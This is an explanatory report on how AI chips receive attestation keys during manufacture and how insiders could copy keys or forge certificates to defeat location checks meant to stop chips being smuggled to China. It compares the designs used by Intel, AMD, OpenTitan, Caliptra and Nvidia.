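# Manufacturer key provisioning and insider threats to chip attestation

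## What does a chip's attestation key prove?

Attestation lets a computing device prove its identity, and often the state of its software, to someone who cannot inspect it. A verifier sends the device a challenge, the device replies with a signed statement, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. Phones and payment cards have used similar procedures for years. Advanced AI chips can also do this, and governments are interested because a chip that can identify itself remotely might also help show which country it is in.

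Attestation depends on a secret number inside the chip, called the device key. Key provisioning is the set of manufacturing steps that give a chip its device key and record or certify the matching public key. An insider is anyone with authorised access to provisioning, including staff of contractors and suppliers. Insiders may be able to copy the secret key or get a false one certified. How much harm this does depends on what the key was meant to prove.

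### Keys, signatures and certificates

In public-key cryptography, a computer picks a very large random number, the private key, and uses it to calculate a second number, the public key. Working out the private key from the public key is practically impossible, so the owner can give the public key to anyone. In one common scheme, the private key is 256 bits long and has about 10^77 possible values, too many to guess.

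A digital signature uses both halves of the key pair. The signer runs a function on the message and the private key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone else can check it by running a second function on the message, the signature and the public key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A successful check therefore means that something holding the private key processed exactly this message. Nothing in the mathematics refers to a chip, a factory or a serial number. The private key is only data, 32 bytes in the scheme just described, so a copy of it produces signatures as valid as the original's.

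The verifier therefore needs a reason to believe that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. Usually the reason is a device certificate, a signed record in which the manufacturer vouches for that connection. A certificate authority (CA), often the manufacturer's own signing system, issues the certificate. To check the CA's signature, the verifier needs the CA's public key and a reason to trust it. That trust usually comes from a chain of certificates, in which a root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs device certificates in bulk. The verifier already holds the root public key, typically because it is built into the verifier's software.

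Chains let the manufacturer lock the root key away and use it only rarely, while the intermediate key signs chips' keys on the production line each day. But the verifier will accept whatever the intermediate key signs, so someone who can get it to sign a public key of their own choosing can make a laptop pass as a genuine AI chip.

A manufacturer can also keep a list of public keys, each recorded with its chip's serial number, instead of issuing device certificates. The verifier checks the key a chip presents against the one on the list. The verifier then has to trust the list rather than a signing key, and anyone who can edit the list can do what a corrupt CA could.

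The CA's private key normally sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. This protects the key well against copying but rather weakly against misuse, since the HSM will sign whatever an authorised user submits. The chip usually stores its own key in a bank of microscopic one-time fuses. Each fuse records one bit, and a burst of current alters it permanently. Designers wire the fuses so that only a small security circuit can read them, and the rest of the chip receives signatures but never the key.

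### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a verifier in the United States wants to hear from a chip that its owner says is in a Malaysian data centre. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip puts the nonce into a statement, usually together with measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of the firmware it loaded at start-up. It signs the statement with its device key and sends it back with its certificates.
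3. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the device certificate and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. The verifier follows the certificates upwards, checking each signature, until it reaches the root key it already trusts.
5. The verifier consults the revocation list, where the manufacturer publishes the certificates it has declared no longer valid.
6. If the statement included measurements, the verifier compares them with the values the manufacturer gives for approved firmware.

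The nonce stops replays. Without it, an owner could record one valid response, sell the chip and replay the recording for years. The revocation list covers only keys that the manufacturer knows are bad, so if someone copies a key undetected, its certificate won't be on the list.

Passing every check shows that something holding the device key signed the nonce after the verifier sent it, that the CA certified that key, and that the manufacturer has not revoked it. To conclude that the chip with this serial number signed the nonce, the verifier must also assume that the key exists nowhere outside the chip and that the CA has only ever certified keys belonging to genuine chips. No remote exchange can test either assumption, because both depend on what happened during manufacture, possibly years earlier. Firmware measurements can't test them either, since someone with a copied key can sign whatever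 measurements the verifier expects.

### Adding a clock

A location check takes the same exchange and times it. No signal outruns light, so a quick reply puts a ceiling on how far away the replying device can be. If the round trip takes time T, the device spends at least time p working on its answer, and c is the speed of light, then the distance d obeys

d ≤ c × (T − p) / 2.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. For example, if a server in Singapore sends a challenge and gets a valid reply 5 milliseconds later, the device is within 750 kilometres, even if the verifier cautiously uses the vacuum speed and sets p to zero. The device could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least about 25 milliseconds. With servers in several cities,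 the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the device has to be where the circles overlap.

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because a cheater can delay a reply but cannot send it before the challenge arrives. A slow reply is only weak evidence of distance, since network congestion or an indirect cable route can also cause delay. A sensible verifier would therefore challenge the chip many times, keep the fastest reply, and become concerned only if every reply was slow.

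The time a chip takes to produce a signature can also be long enough to matter at this scale. Subtracting a typical figure for p gives a tighter circle, but each millisecond subtracted removes 150 kilometres from the estimate, and an impostor with a copy of the key on a faster processor could use the time saved to answer from outside the circle. A cryptographic technique called distance bounding is a partial remedy. The device answers a series of very simple timed challenges and signs a record of them afterwards, when time no longer matters.

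These checks locate whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip. Suppose someone copies a chip's device key onto a cheap computer, leaves the computer in the approved Malaysian data centre and ships the chip to China. When the server in Singapore sends its challenge, the computer signs it and replies in 5 milliseconds. The signature, certificates, revocation list and timing are all in order, and the check correctly shows that a copy of the key is in Malaysia, even though the chip is in China. A smuggler without a copy would have to forward each challenge to the chip in China and wait for the reply, and the added delay would reveal that the chip had moved. The timing therefore helps locate the chip only as long as the key cannot leave it.

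Timing also doesn't show a verifier who is using a chip. This matters to US lawmakers, who worry both about chips reaching China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia and about Chinese companies renting time on chips abroad, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. A location check can help with the smuggling but not with the renting.

### What the proposals take for granted

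The best-known policy proposals for such checks date from 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued for building export-control and oversight functions on security hardware in AI chips, much of which already existed in some form. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), worked out the timing approach and preferred it to satellite positioning, whose signals are easy to fake. Both schemes need every chip to hold a secret that its owner cannot extract, even in a laboratory. It is equally important that nobody kept a copy when the secret was made. Better chip design can prevent extraction, but whether anyone kept a copy depends on the conduct of the manufacturer and its suppliers.

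*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines a different mechanism called "offline licensing", in which a chip runs without restriction only while it has a valid licence signed by whoever controls the licensing. The chip verifies the licence, so the most valuable secret is now the issuer's signing key. Anyone who stole that one key could license every chip in the scheme. Each chip still needs an identity that nobody can transfer, or one licence would work on many chips.

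### Law and vendor software in late 2026

Chip attestation matters beyond specialists because the US Congress is close to requiring something like it. According to Mollman, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

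The main legislative answer to smuggling is the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and was not yet law as of 4 December 2026. Its supporters have been trying to attach it and two other China-related chip bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). They were already trying by July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered the Chinese reaction. In November the three bills were still only candidates for inclusion, according to *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales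 to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed, that House and Senate leaders already agreed, and that the full text was due within days. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require location checks, though. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" need not mean unannounced,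 so a customer could hide problems before the inspectors arrive. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect pressure for electronic verification.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives the choices as inspections, company attestations and location signals, or "pings", from the chip, and calls the pings the toughest. (A company attestation here is presumably a firm's written word, with no cryptography in it.)

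The March text specifies techniques that are feasible "on such date of enactment". New security circuits take years to reach the market, so a ping requirement that took effect around the end of 2027 would probably have to rely on whatever keys manufacturers already put into their chips and whatever process they use to put them there.

The feasibility of pings has been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's people had said in private, though never in writing, that of course they could do it. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster's account is second-hand, and as a cosponsor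 of the act he has an interest in its passage.

It got some support on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The company describes the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* interprets it as covering any foreign cloud provider that rents out Nvidia's data-centre chips. It does not appear to cover other kinds of buyers. Nvidia will also continue to check customer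 sites in person after shipment.

Nvidia's announcement did not explain how the software establishes a location or what part the device key plays. If the software relies on a timed and signed reply, the location check is only as reliable as the keys are secret. At 32 bytes each, the private keys of 100,000 chips would fit in a file of about 3 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photo. Nvidia may well not keep such a file, but an auditor at BIS would want to know whether it does.

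### Where in manufacture a key could go in

Several companies, often in several countries, work on a chip before a customer switches it on. In wafer fabrication, a factory known as a fab builds the circuits for many chips on each disc of silicon. At wafer test, a machine touches fine probes to each chip while it is still part of the disc, powers it up and marks the failures. In packaging, a plant cuts the disc apart and mounts each good chip on a base with its connections and, for AI chips, stacks of fast memory. Final test checks the finished packages and sorts them by performance. In board and server assembly, a contractor solders the packages onto circuit boards and builds the boards into the machines that customers buy. A chip can receive or create its own key as soon as it has power, so this can happen at any stage from wafer test onwards. A firm like Nvidia, which designs chips but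 does not run the fabs, may have none of its own employees present when the key goes in.

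## How do device keys get into chips?

When a chip first receives power, at wafer test, it has the same circuits as the other chips on the wafer and a bank of blank fuses. The manufacturer can write in a secret generated by another machine (key injection) or have the chip generate its own secret and export only the public key (on-chip key generation). Many recent chips also use derivation, which means they compute their signing keys from one permanent secret each time they start up. That secret is usually injected or generated on the chip, but in some designs it comes from random physical differences in the silicon.

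### Writing the key in

Key injection is the older approach. Makers of SIM cards and payment cards rely on it, and an injection line for processors might work like this:

1. An HSM in a guarded room generates a key pair for each chip, often in large batches.
2. The HSM encrypts the private keys and releases them to a server at the test plant.
3. The tester, the machine that powers up the chip, writes one private key into the chip's fuses.
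4. The manufacturer's CA signs a device certificate for the matching public key.
5. The tester closes the fuses to outside reading, and every machine that handled the private key should delete its copy.

The HSM's protection ends at step 2. Under Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026), the published rules for one commercial HSM, private keys cannot enter or leave the HSM unencrypted. The keys therefore travel encrypted, and something at the other end must decrypt them. A blank chip can't do this because it has no secret of its own yet. Designers can build a decryption key into the circuits, but then every chip made to that design normally shares it. Otherwise the tester, or a server beside it, decrypts each device key and sends it to the chip unencrypted.

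A private key may exist outside the chip for only a few seconds if the machines generate and deliver it on demand, or for days if the plant keeps a stock of keys so that a network failure doesn't stop the line. A hypothetical plant that tests 10,000 chips a day and keeps a week's stock would have 70,000 device keys on site. The people who could copy one include the HSM's administrators, whoever controls the decryption key, the engineers who maintain the tester's software and anyone with access to the backups. Deletion is also hard to prove, because a manufacturer can show an auditor its procedure, but a copy that someone made beforehand leaves no trace in the chip.

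Manufacturers accept this for practical reasons. Tester time is expensive, and writing a ready-made key to the chip uses very little of it. The chip also doesn't need a good random number generator. Some systems need a second copy of the key anyway, because the device and the verifier share one secret, as a SIM card and its phone network do.

### Letting the chip make the key

With on-chip generation, the tester starts a small program on the chip. The program takes random bits from a circuit that amplifies electrical noise, burns them into the chip's fuses, and computes the public key. The chip then sends a certificate signing request (CSR), a message that contains the public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The manufacturer's CA checks the signature and issues the device certificate.

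When a chip generates its own private key, the key never exists outside the chip, so no administrator or tester has one to copy. To learn it, an insider would have to attack the chip itself, for example through altered firmware, a debugging port left open, or a random number generator sabotaged so that the insider can predict its output. Injection gives insiders many more opportunities, so for signing keys, on-chip generation looks clearly better at limiting insider threats.

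It protects the certificate less. A draft from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that sets standards for data-centre hardware, describes a drawback in the usual way of requesting a CSR from a device: only the key being certified signs the request. A laptop can also generate a key pair and sign a request, so the CA has to trust that each request came from the tester and that the tester was connected to a real chip. An insider who can slip an extra request into the queue can therefore get a valid certificate for a key of their own choosing, without copying anything.

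A chip could authenticate its own request if it already shared a secret with the manufacturer, but someone would have had to put that secret in the chip or record it. Intel chose roughly this arrangement.

### Computing keys from one secret

A chip that derives its keys runs its permanent secret and other information through a one-way function, whose output reveals nothing useful about the secret. The same inputs always produce the same key, so the chip never has to store it. Changing the other information produces an unrelated key, so one bank of fuses can supply as many keys as the designers want. But the function is usually public, and the other inputs are often easy to find out. In that case, anyone who copies the permanent secret can compute every key derived from it, including keys the chip has not used yet.

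The most widely used scheme of this kind is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. Its permanent secret is the unique device secret, or UDS. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes a simple implementation with HMAC, a common function that mixes a secret key into a hash. The UDS is the key, a description of the next piece of code is the input, and the output is a new secret called the compound device identifier (CDI). The process can repeat as each layer of firmware starts the next:

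CDI₁ = HMAC(UDS, measurement of the first firmware)

CDI₂ = HMAC(CDI₁, measurement of the next firmware)

Each layer can derive a signing key from its secret, use that key to certify the next layer's public key, and erase its secret before handing over control. The hardware blocks access to the UDS until the next reset, so only a small piece of trusted code can read it, and only briefly at start-up. If an attacker changes the firmware, the measurement changes and so does the CDI, and the chip can no longer produce the approved firmware's signing key.

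DICE was designed to protect against malicious software on the device, and it does that well, but it doesn't protect against someone copying the UDS in the factory. Anyone who has the UDS can run the same calculation on a laptop, using the measurements of approved firmware, and get exactly the keys the genuine chip would have.

### Secrets from the silicon itself

A physical unclonable function (PUF) gives a chip a secret without anyone having to write it in. One common type uses ordinary memory cells, each a balanced circuit that settles to 0 or 1 when the chip powers on. Accidental differences between a cell's transistors make most cells settle to the same value each time. The pattern across a few thousand cells differs unpredictably from chip to chip and stays fairly stable within one chip.

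A single wrong bit makes a key useless, and the cells are only fairly stable. The factory therefore enrols each chip, which reads its cells and stores some error-correction data. At later start-ups the chip reads the cells again and uses this data to recover exactly the same secret. Suppose each cell comes up wrong 10 per cent of the time and the chip takes a majority vote of 15 cells for each bit of a 256-bit secret. Any one bit then fails about 3 times in 100,000, and the whole secret fails in slightly under 1 per cent of start-ups. That is too often for a product, so real designs use stronger error-correcting codes.

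The secret exists only while the chip has power, so a laboratory that opens the chip finds no key in the fuses. However, a malicious test program at the factory could still send the secret out during enrolment, and the CA still has to decide whether a public key came from a real chip. Some PUF systems don't use keys. The manufacturer records how each chip responds to a long list of inputs, and the verifier later repeats one of those inputs and checks whether the response matches. Anyone who copies the recorded list can imitate the chip, so the list is effectively a key database.

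### Copies that manufacturers need

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, and prove this to a remote verifier. An SGX processor stores two secrets in its fuses. Intel generates the provisioning secret at its key generation facility and keeps a copy. The seal secret is generated inside the processor during production, and Intel says it does not keep a copy.

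Intel solves the problem of the laptop with a CSR by keeping a copy of the provisioning secret. In the original SGX scheme, a special Intel enclave on the customer's processor derives a key from the provisioning secret and uses it to show Intel's provisioning service that the processor has the secret. The service derives the same key from its own copy. If the keys match, Intel knows the processor is genuine, wherever the machine is, and helps it obtain an attestation key. The enclave then encrypts the attestation key with a key derived from the seal secret and stores the result on the computer's disk.

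The drawback is a database with a secret for every processor. *Key derivation*, an unofficial set of notes, describes it as a group of secure databases and says Intel does not know the seal secret. The notes are a weak source by themselves, but their account fits the design, which works only if Intel can repeat the processor's calculation.

The seal secret protects data that customers' programs save to disk, so Intel could decrypt that data if it had a copy of the secret. A user called essencejay asked on Intel's support forum how the secret stays private if it originates during manufacturing and Intel is the manufacturer. The answer was that Intel does make the processors but "does not keep the root seal key". That may well be true, and Intel has a commercial reason not to keep the key, but customers cannot check.

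For servers with more than one processor, Intel also registers "platform root keys" that all the processors in a server share, according to Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands*. Processors can't share a key until somebody has put them in the same machine, so part of the server's identity dates from assembly, after the chips have left Intel's factories.

AMD's equivalent technology, Secure Encrypted Virtualization, encrypts the memory of virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. The chip signs attestations with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*, documentation from a software vendor, explains that the chip derives this key from its own secrets and the version of its security firmware. The chip can compute the key for its current firmware version or any older one, but not for a newer one. When AMD fixes a flaw,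 updated chips start signing with a new key, and a verifier can refuse the old one.

A chain of one-way hashes gives this property. In simplified form, with H as the hash function and s(v) as the secret value for firmware version v,

s(v − 1) = H(s(v)).

Firmware at version 8 receives s(8). It can hash that to get s(7), and again to get s(6), but it would have to reverse the hash to get s(9), which is practically impossible. AMD calls such a chain a "hash stick".

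The way AMD issues certificates suggests that it keeps the chip secrets or something equivalent. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes how anyone can download from AMD a certificate for the public key of one physical processor with one particular set of firmware. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) has a section on fetching certificates for new firmware versions in advance. To certify the key that a chip will have after an update, AMD must know the public key before the chip has computed it. It is far more likely that AMD holds the chip's secret, or a value derived from it, and calculates the public key itself than that it recorded a key for every possible version at the factory. The version on earlier models has four parts of one byte each, which makes about 4 billion combinations per chip.

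The copies of the chip secrets appear to be well protected technically. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines the key distribution system as a set of hardware security modules (HSMs) with supporting hardware and software, which is much safer than a file on a server. But the secrets then also exist outside the chips, so the staff who run the HSMs matter as much to security as those who run the testers.

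The same document covers a different signing key, the VLEK, which a cloud provider can request from AMD and load at its own site into processors it already owns, long after they were manufactured. AMD creates these keys for a provider rather than for a chip. A VLEK signature can therefore show which provider a processor belongs to but not which processor it is, so a location check would need the VCEK.

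### Closing the chip before the secret goes in

A factory needs deep access to a chip to test it. A tester can use a debugging port to read internal memory and load its own software, which an insider would also want to do once the device key is in place. Designers deal with this conflict through lifecycle states, which are stages recorded permanently in the chip that determine which ports are open.

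The OpenTitan project, which develops an open-source design for a security chip, publishes its provisioning procedure as well as its circuits. At wafer test, the tester first writes a device identifier and a set of unlock tokens, which work like passwords, into each chip. The tokens reach the chip unencrypted. A dedicated computer at the plant, called a provisioning appliance, can collect the identifiers and tokens and send them in encrypted form to a central service. The wafers then travel to the packaging and final test site locked, with their debugging ports closed, so anyone who steals them on the way can't easily tamper with them.

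At final test, the tester presents a token to unlock the chip, then loads firmware through the debugging port to fix the non-secret settings, including the keys that determine which software the chip accepts at start-up. A further token moves the chip into its production state and closes the test ports. The device secrets go in only after this. The chip then locks the part of its memory that holds them, and OpenTitan's *Software APIs* include a function that checks for this lock. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* adds that certain transitions require values unique to the device and cannot be reversed.

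The order of these steps keeps the secret away from an open debugging port. The tester can still do harm, since it loaded the firmware and settings on which everything later depends. The central service has to authenticate the appliance for the same reason, and the appliance must be able to store messages in case the network fails. OpenTitan's designers evidently expected factories to have unreliable connections, and some sensitive material to be stored in a device on site as a result.

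An OpenTitan manufacturer can generate a chip's secrets in an offline HSM and inject them, or have the chip generate them and then certify the chip's public key. The open design therefore doesn't reveal whether a particular manufacturer has copies of the secrets, so a customer would have to ask which method it used.

OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes how the chip derives a private key from a root key during start-up, then erases the private key before the next stage of software runs. The private key belongs to the chip's "Creator Identity", the identity that the manufacturer vouches for. The root key remains for the life of the chip.

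OpenTitan chips also have an Owner Identity, which belongs to the party that controls the device's software. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes how a chip goes from owned to unowned and then to a new owner, who installs new keys. This suits a company that buys used servers and doesn't want to depend on the seller's secrets. It would weaken an export check, though, because a smuggler could replace the old identity by transferring ownership. The verifier would need to check the Creator Identity, which depends on the factory and which the owner cannot replace.

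### Adding a secret after the factory

Caliptra is an open design for a security block that companies can build into larger data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project, so it is a reasonable guide to where AI chips may be heading. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware organisation, hosts it. The *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes lifecycle states much like OpenTitan's. A chip can only move forward through these states, and it keeps its current state after a restart. The factory programs different groups of fuses in different states.

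Caliptra uses DICE with two secret inputs, while a basic DICE chip has one. CHIPS Alliance documentation lists 512 bits of fuses for the UDS seed, which is written at the factory, and 256 bits for "field entropy", random data that can be added after the chip reaches its owner. The fuses hold both in scrambled form, and the security block unscrambles them with a key built into the hardware. The scrambling helps against someone who opens the chip and reads the fuses under a microscope, but it does little against an insider who saw the original value.

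The factory secret, too, can come from either the chip maker or the chip itself. Version 2 of the CHIPS Alliance specification includes a manufacturing flow in which Caliptra's permanent start-up code takes the secret from the chip's random number generator and burns it into the fuses.

At start-up, Caliptra first derives a factory identity key from the UDS. During manufacture the chip sends out a CSR for this key, and the chip maker certifies it. Caliptra then mixes in the field entropy and derives a second key, the local identity key:

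factory key = F(UDS)

local key = F(UDS, field entropy)

An insider who copied the UDS at the factory can compute the factory key but not the local key, which also depends on the field entropy. Field entropy is meant partly to limit what someone could do with recorded factory secrets.

How much it limits them depends on the verifier. In Caliptra's certificate chain, the factory key signs the certificate for the local key, so a thief with the factory key can create a local key and sign a certificate for it, and the resulting chain will look valid. To catch this, the verifier must already have the genuine local public key, either from a record made when the field entropy was added or from a certificate issued by someone other than the manufacturer. The Open Compute Project draft provides for the second option with a procedure for checking a key on the device and issuing a new certificate for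 it.

Caliptra is mainly designed for an owner who wants protection from the supply chain, such as a cloud company that doesn't want to rely on a chip maker's factory, but under export controls the owner may be the suspect. If the owner supplies the 256 bits of field entropy and keeps a copy, the owner and a factory insider together have both halves of the secret and can compute the local key on any computer. Field entropy would help an export authority only if the chip generated the value internally, or if someone the authority trusts added it and recorded the resulting public key.

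### What Nvidia has published

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the chips at the centre of the export debate, have had individual identity keys since at least the H100. The white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) has the most informative sentence on where the keys come from. It says that each H100 has a unique private identity key burned into its fuses, that the public key "is retained", and that "all copies of these private keys are destroyed during the manufacturing process".

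The reference to destroying copies suggests key injection, or at least generation outside the GPU, because a key that the GPU generated itself and never released would have no copies to destroy. But this is only one sentence, in a paper that Nvidia released for early access with a warning that early software might not support all of the paper's claims. Nvidia may also have changed its process since. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the edition that covers the newer Blackwell chips, still mentions a key fused onto the GPU but doesn't mention destroying copies. That omission is weak evidence of a change, because the new edition drops the whole chapter on attesting a GPU, which contained the sentence.

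Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together the rest of the system from patents, talks, experiments and Nvidia's open-source driver. Their paper, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), describes a chain of five certificates on the H100, from the top down: root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation. An Nvidia "Provisioner CA" signs the device identity certificate. The device identity key signs the certificate for an attestation key, which signs the attestation reports.

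Nertney writes that the GPU derives its attestation key deterministically at each full reset, and Gu and colleagues explain that measurements of certain security fuses go into the calculation. Deriving the key this way gives no protection if the identity key leaks, because someone with a copy of the identity key could make up a new attestation key and sign a certificate for it without working out the GPU's real one.

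Even with access to the hardware, Gu and colleagues could not establish which security processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report. Nvidia's patents describe one processor that both reads the identity key and produces the report, while a company presentation suggests that a different one produces it. They point out that the difference doesn't affect users. They also say the key is burned during "silicon manufacturing", which could mean several stages and several companies.

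Nvidia has been more open about the certificates in its networking equipment. For the trays of switches that connect GPUs in a large system, Nvidia (2026) documents a root CA, a CA below it at the company's headquarters, and a third layer of "provisioning facility" CAs that directly certify the devices. Each manufacturing facility has multiple CAs in this third layer. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page lists several of them, numbered, for the switch trays in its Vera Rubin systems. The Provisioner CA for GPUs may work the same way, though its name is only suggestive evidence. If it does, each site has its own CAs that can certify new GPUs. Nvidia could then revoke one site's CAs without affecting the others, but it would have more signing systems to guard.

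Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the identity keys in GB200 switch systems as held only by the parts that sign with them. That would be true of a key generated on the chip, but also of an injected key if no other copies remain. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the ConnectX-8 network chip receives a device certificate during manufacturing and creates further DICE certificates at each start-up. Customers can also install their own certificate chains in its spare slots. Nvidia supports only its own attestation certificates on the separate security chips that protect some of its other hardware.

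Nvidia doesn't state in any of these documents where its GPUs' identity keys are generated, which company runs the equipment, or whether the keys come from an HSM, a tester or the GPU. It also doesn't explain how it destroys the copies that Nertney mentions, how long they exist beforehand, or whether anyone outside the company has checked. Two other public sources may have more detail. Nvidia's device identity website has a section for certificate policies, which CAs usually use to describe how they guard their keys and vet requests. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announced that the H100 had passed a US government security validation, which comes with a public policy listing the keys inside the product. But the validation covers the finished product and isn't an audit of the factory where the identity key was inserted.

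### The systems compared

The table gives the position for each secret and marks the entries that rest on inference. A later step can often change a derived key, but no documented step in any of these systems replaces the factory secret it is derived from. This limits how a manufacturer can recover from a breach.

| System and secret | Who generates it | Does anyone keep a copy? | What can a later step replace? |
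|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, provisioning secret | Intel, at its key generation facility | Yes, Intel | Keys derived from it, but not the secret |
| Intel SGX, seal secret | The processor, during production | Intel says no | Keys derived from it, but not the secret |
| AMD, chip secret behind the VCEK | Not stated in the AMD documents cited here | Probably AMD, which can certify future keys (inference) | The signing key, through a firmware update |
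| AMD, VLEK | AMD's key distribution system | Yes, AMD | The whole key, since the provider can load a new one |
| OpenTitan, creator root key | The manufacturer's HSM or the chip | Depends on the manufacturer | The Owner Identity, through ownership transfer, but not the Creator Identity |
| Caliptra, UDS | The chip maker or the chip | Depends on the chip maker | The local key, through field entropy, but not the factory key |
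| Nvidia H100, identity key | Not stated; probably a machine outside the GPU (inference) | Nvidia says it destroys all copies | No documented replacement; each reset only regenerates the attestation key |

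## What could someone do with stolen provisioning secrets?

A smuggler needs an insider's help to make ordinary computers in a Malaysian data centre answer location checks for AI chips that are really in China. The kind of help depends on how the verifier checks the replies. A careful verifier can block attacks that use the manufacturer's stolen signing key, but copies of the smuggled chips' own keys are much harder to deal with.

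### What an insider could take

An insider could copy individual device keys, for example from an injection line. Richardson (2025) warns in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* that both people and compromised equipment in the factory can expose keys generated outside the device. Each copied key lets a computer pass as one chip, provided the thief also has that chip's certificate, which is not secret.

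A manufacturer that doesn't want to store a separate secret for every chip can calculate them all from one master secret, K:

device secret = F(K, serial number)

Here F is a one-way function. K might be only 32 bytes long, but anyone who copies it can calculate the secret of every chip in the series, including chips that the factory has not made yet. K is also more practical for the smuggler than copies of individual keys, because it works for any chip in the series that the smuggler can buy, so the insider doesn't have to make sure that the smuggler gets particular chips.

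A batch of seeds is nearly as useful. Richardson describes one arrangement in which the silicon supplier puts a different random seed in each chip and gives the device manufacturer a copy. The manufacturer uses it to calculate the chip's key pair and issue a certificate, and can then destroy the seed. The seeds usually travel in batches, often by courier, and Richardson considers this transfer the weakest link in the process.

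An insider who can't copy any keys may still be able to slip an extra request into the CA's queue and get a certificate for a chip that does not exist. Richardson treats this as a serious failure, but not one that forces the CA to start over, because its key is still secret.

Someone who steals the CA's signing key can issue any number of certificates without the CA's involvement and can link an existing chip's serial number to a new key. If the same key signs the revocation lists, the thief can also revoke genuine chips, which could make an honest customer look like a smuggler. The damage depends on which CA the key belongs to. For example, the theft of a key from one of Nvidia's factory-level CAs should be less damaging than the theft of the root key.

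An insider might also get write access to the registry, which records each chip's public key by serial number. They could then replace a chip's registered public key with another one. Read access alone would gain a thief little, since public keys are not secret.

Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its key with tools such as focused ion beams, according to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). An attacker without a stolen key could relay each challenge to the genuine chip, but the added delay reveals the relay.

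### How three verifiers would respond

A certificate verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the root and consults the revocation list. It has no list of the chips that exist, so it accepts any identity that the CA appears to have certified.

Nvidia's existing tools look closest to this. Nvidia lists three services: one checks attestations, one supplies reference values for firmware, and one reports whether a certificate is still valid. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user of Nvidia's developer forum summarises the GPU procedure and doesn't mention a comparison with a list of registered keys. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile networks, points out that the attestation service doesn't establish a chip's location either.

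A registry verifier makes the same checks, then looks up the chip's serial number and compares the public key in the certificate with the registered one. Nvidia could presumably do this for the H100, since it said in its 2023 white paper that it keeps each chip's public key. A duplicate verifier makes all of these checks and also records where each identity has replied from. If one identity replies from two places at once, more than one device has the key.

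The table shows whether each verifier would accept the computers in Malaysia as genuine chips.

| What the thief has | Certificate verifier | Registry verifier | Duplicate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of device keys | Accepts: the certificates are genuine | Accepts: the keys match the registry | Accepts only if the original chips stay silent |
| Master secret | Accepts, for any chip in the series | Accepts, for any chip in the series | Accepts only if the original chips stay silent |
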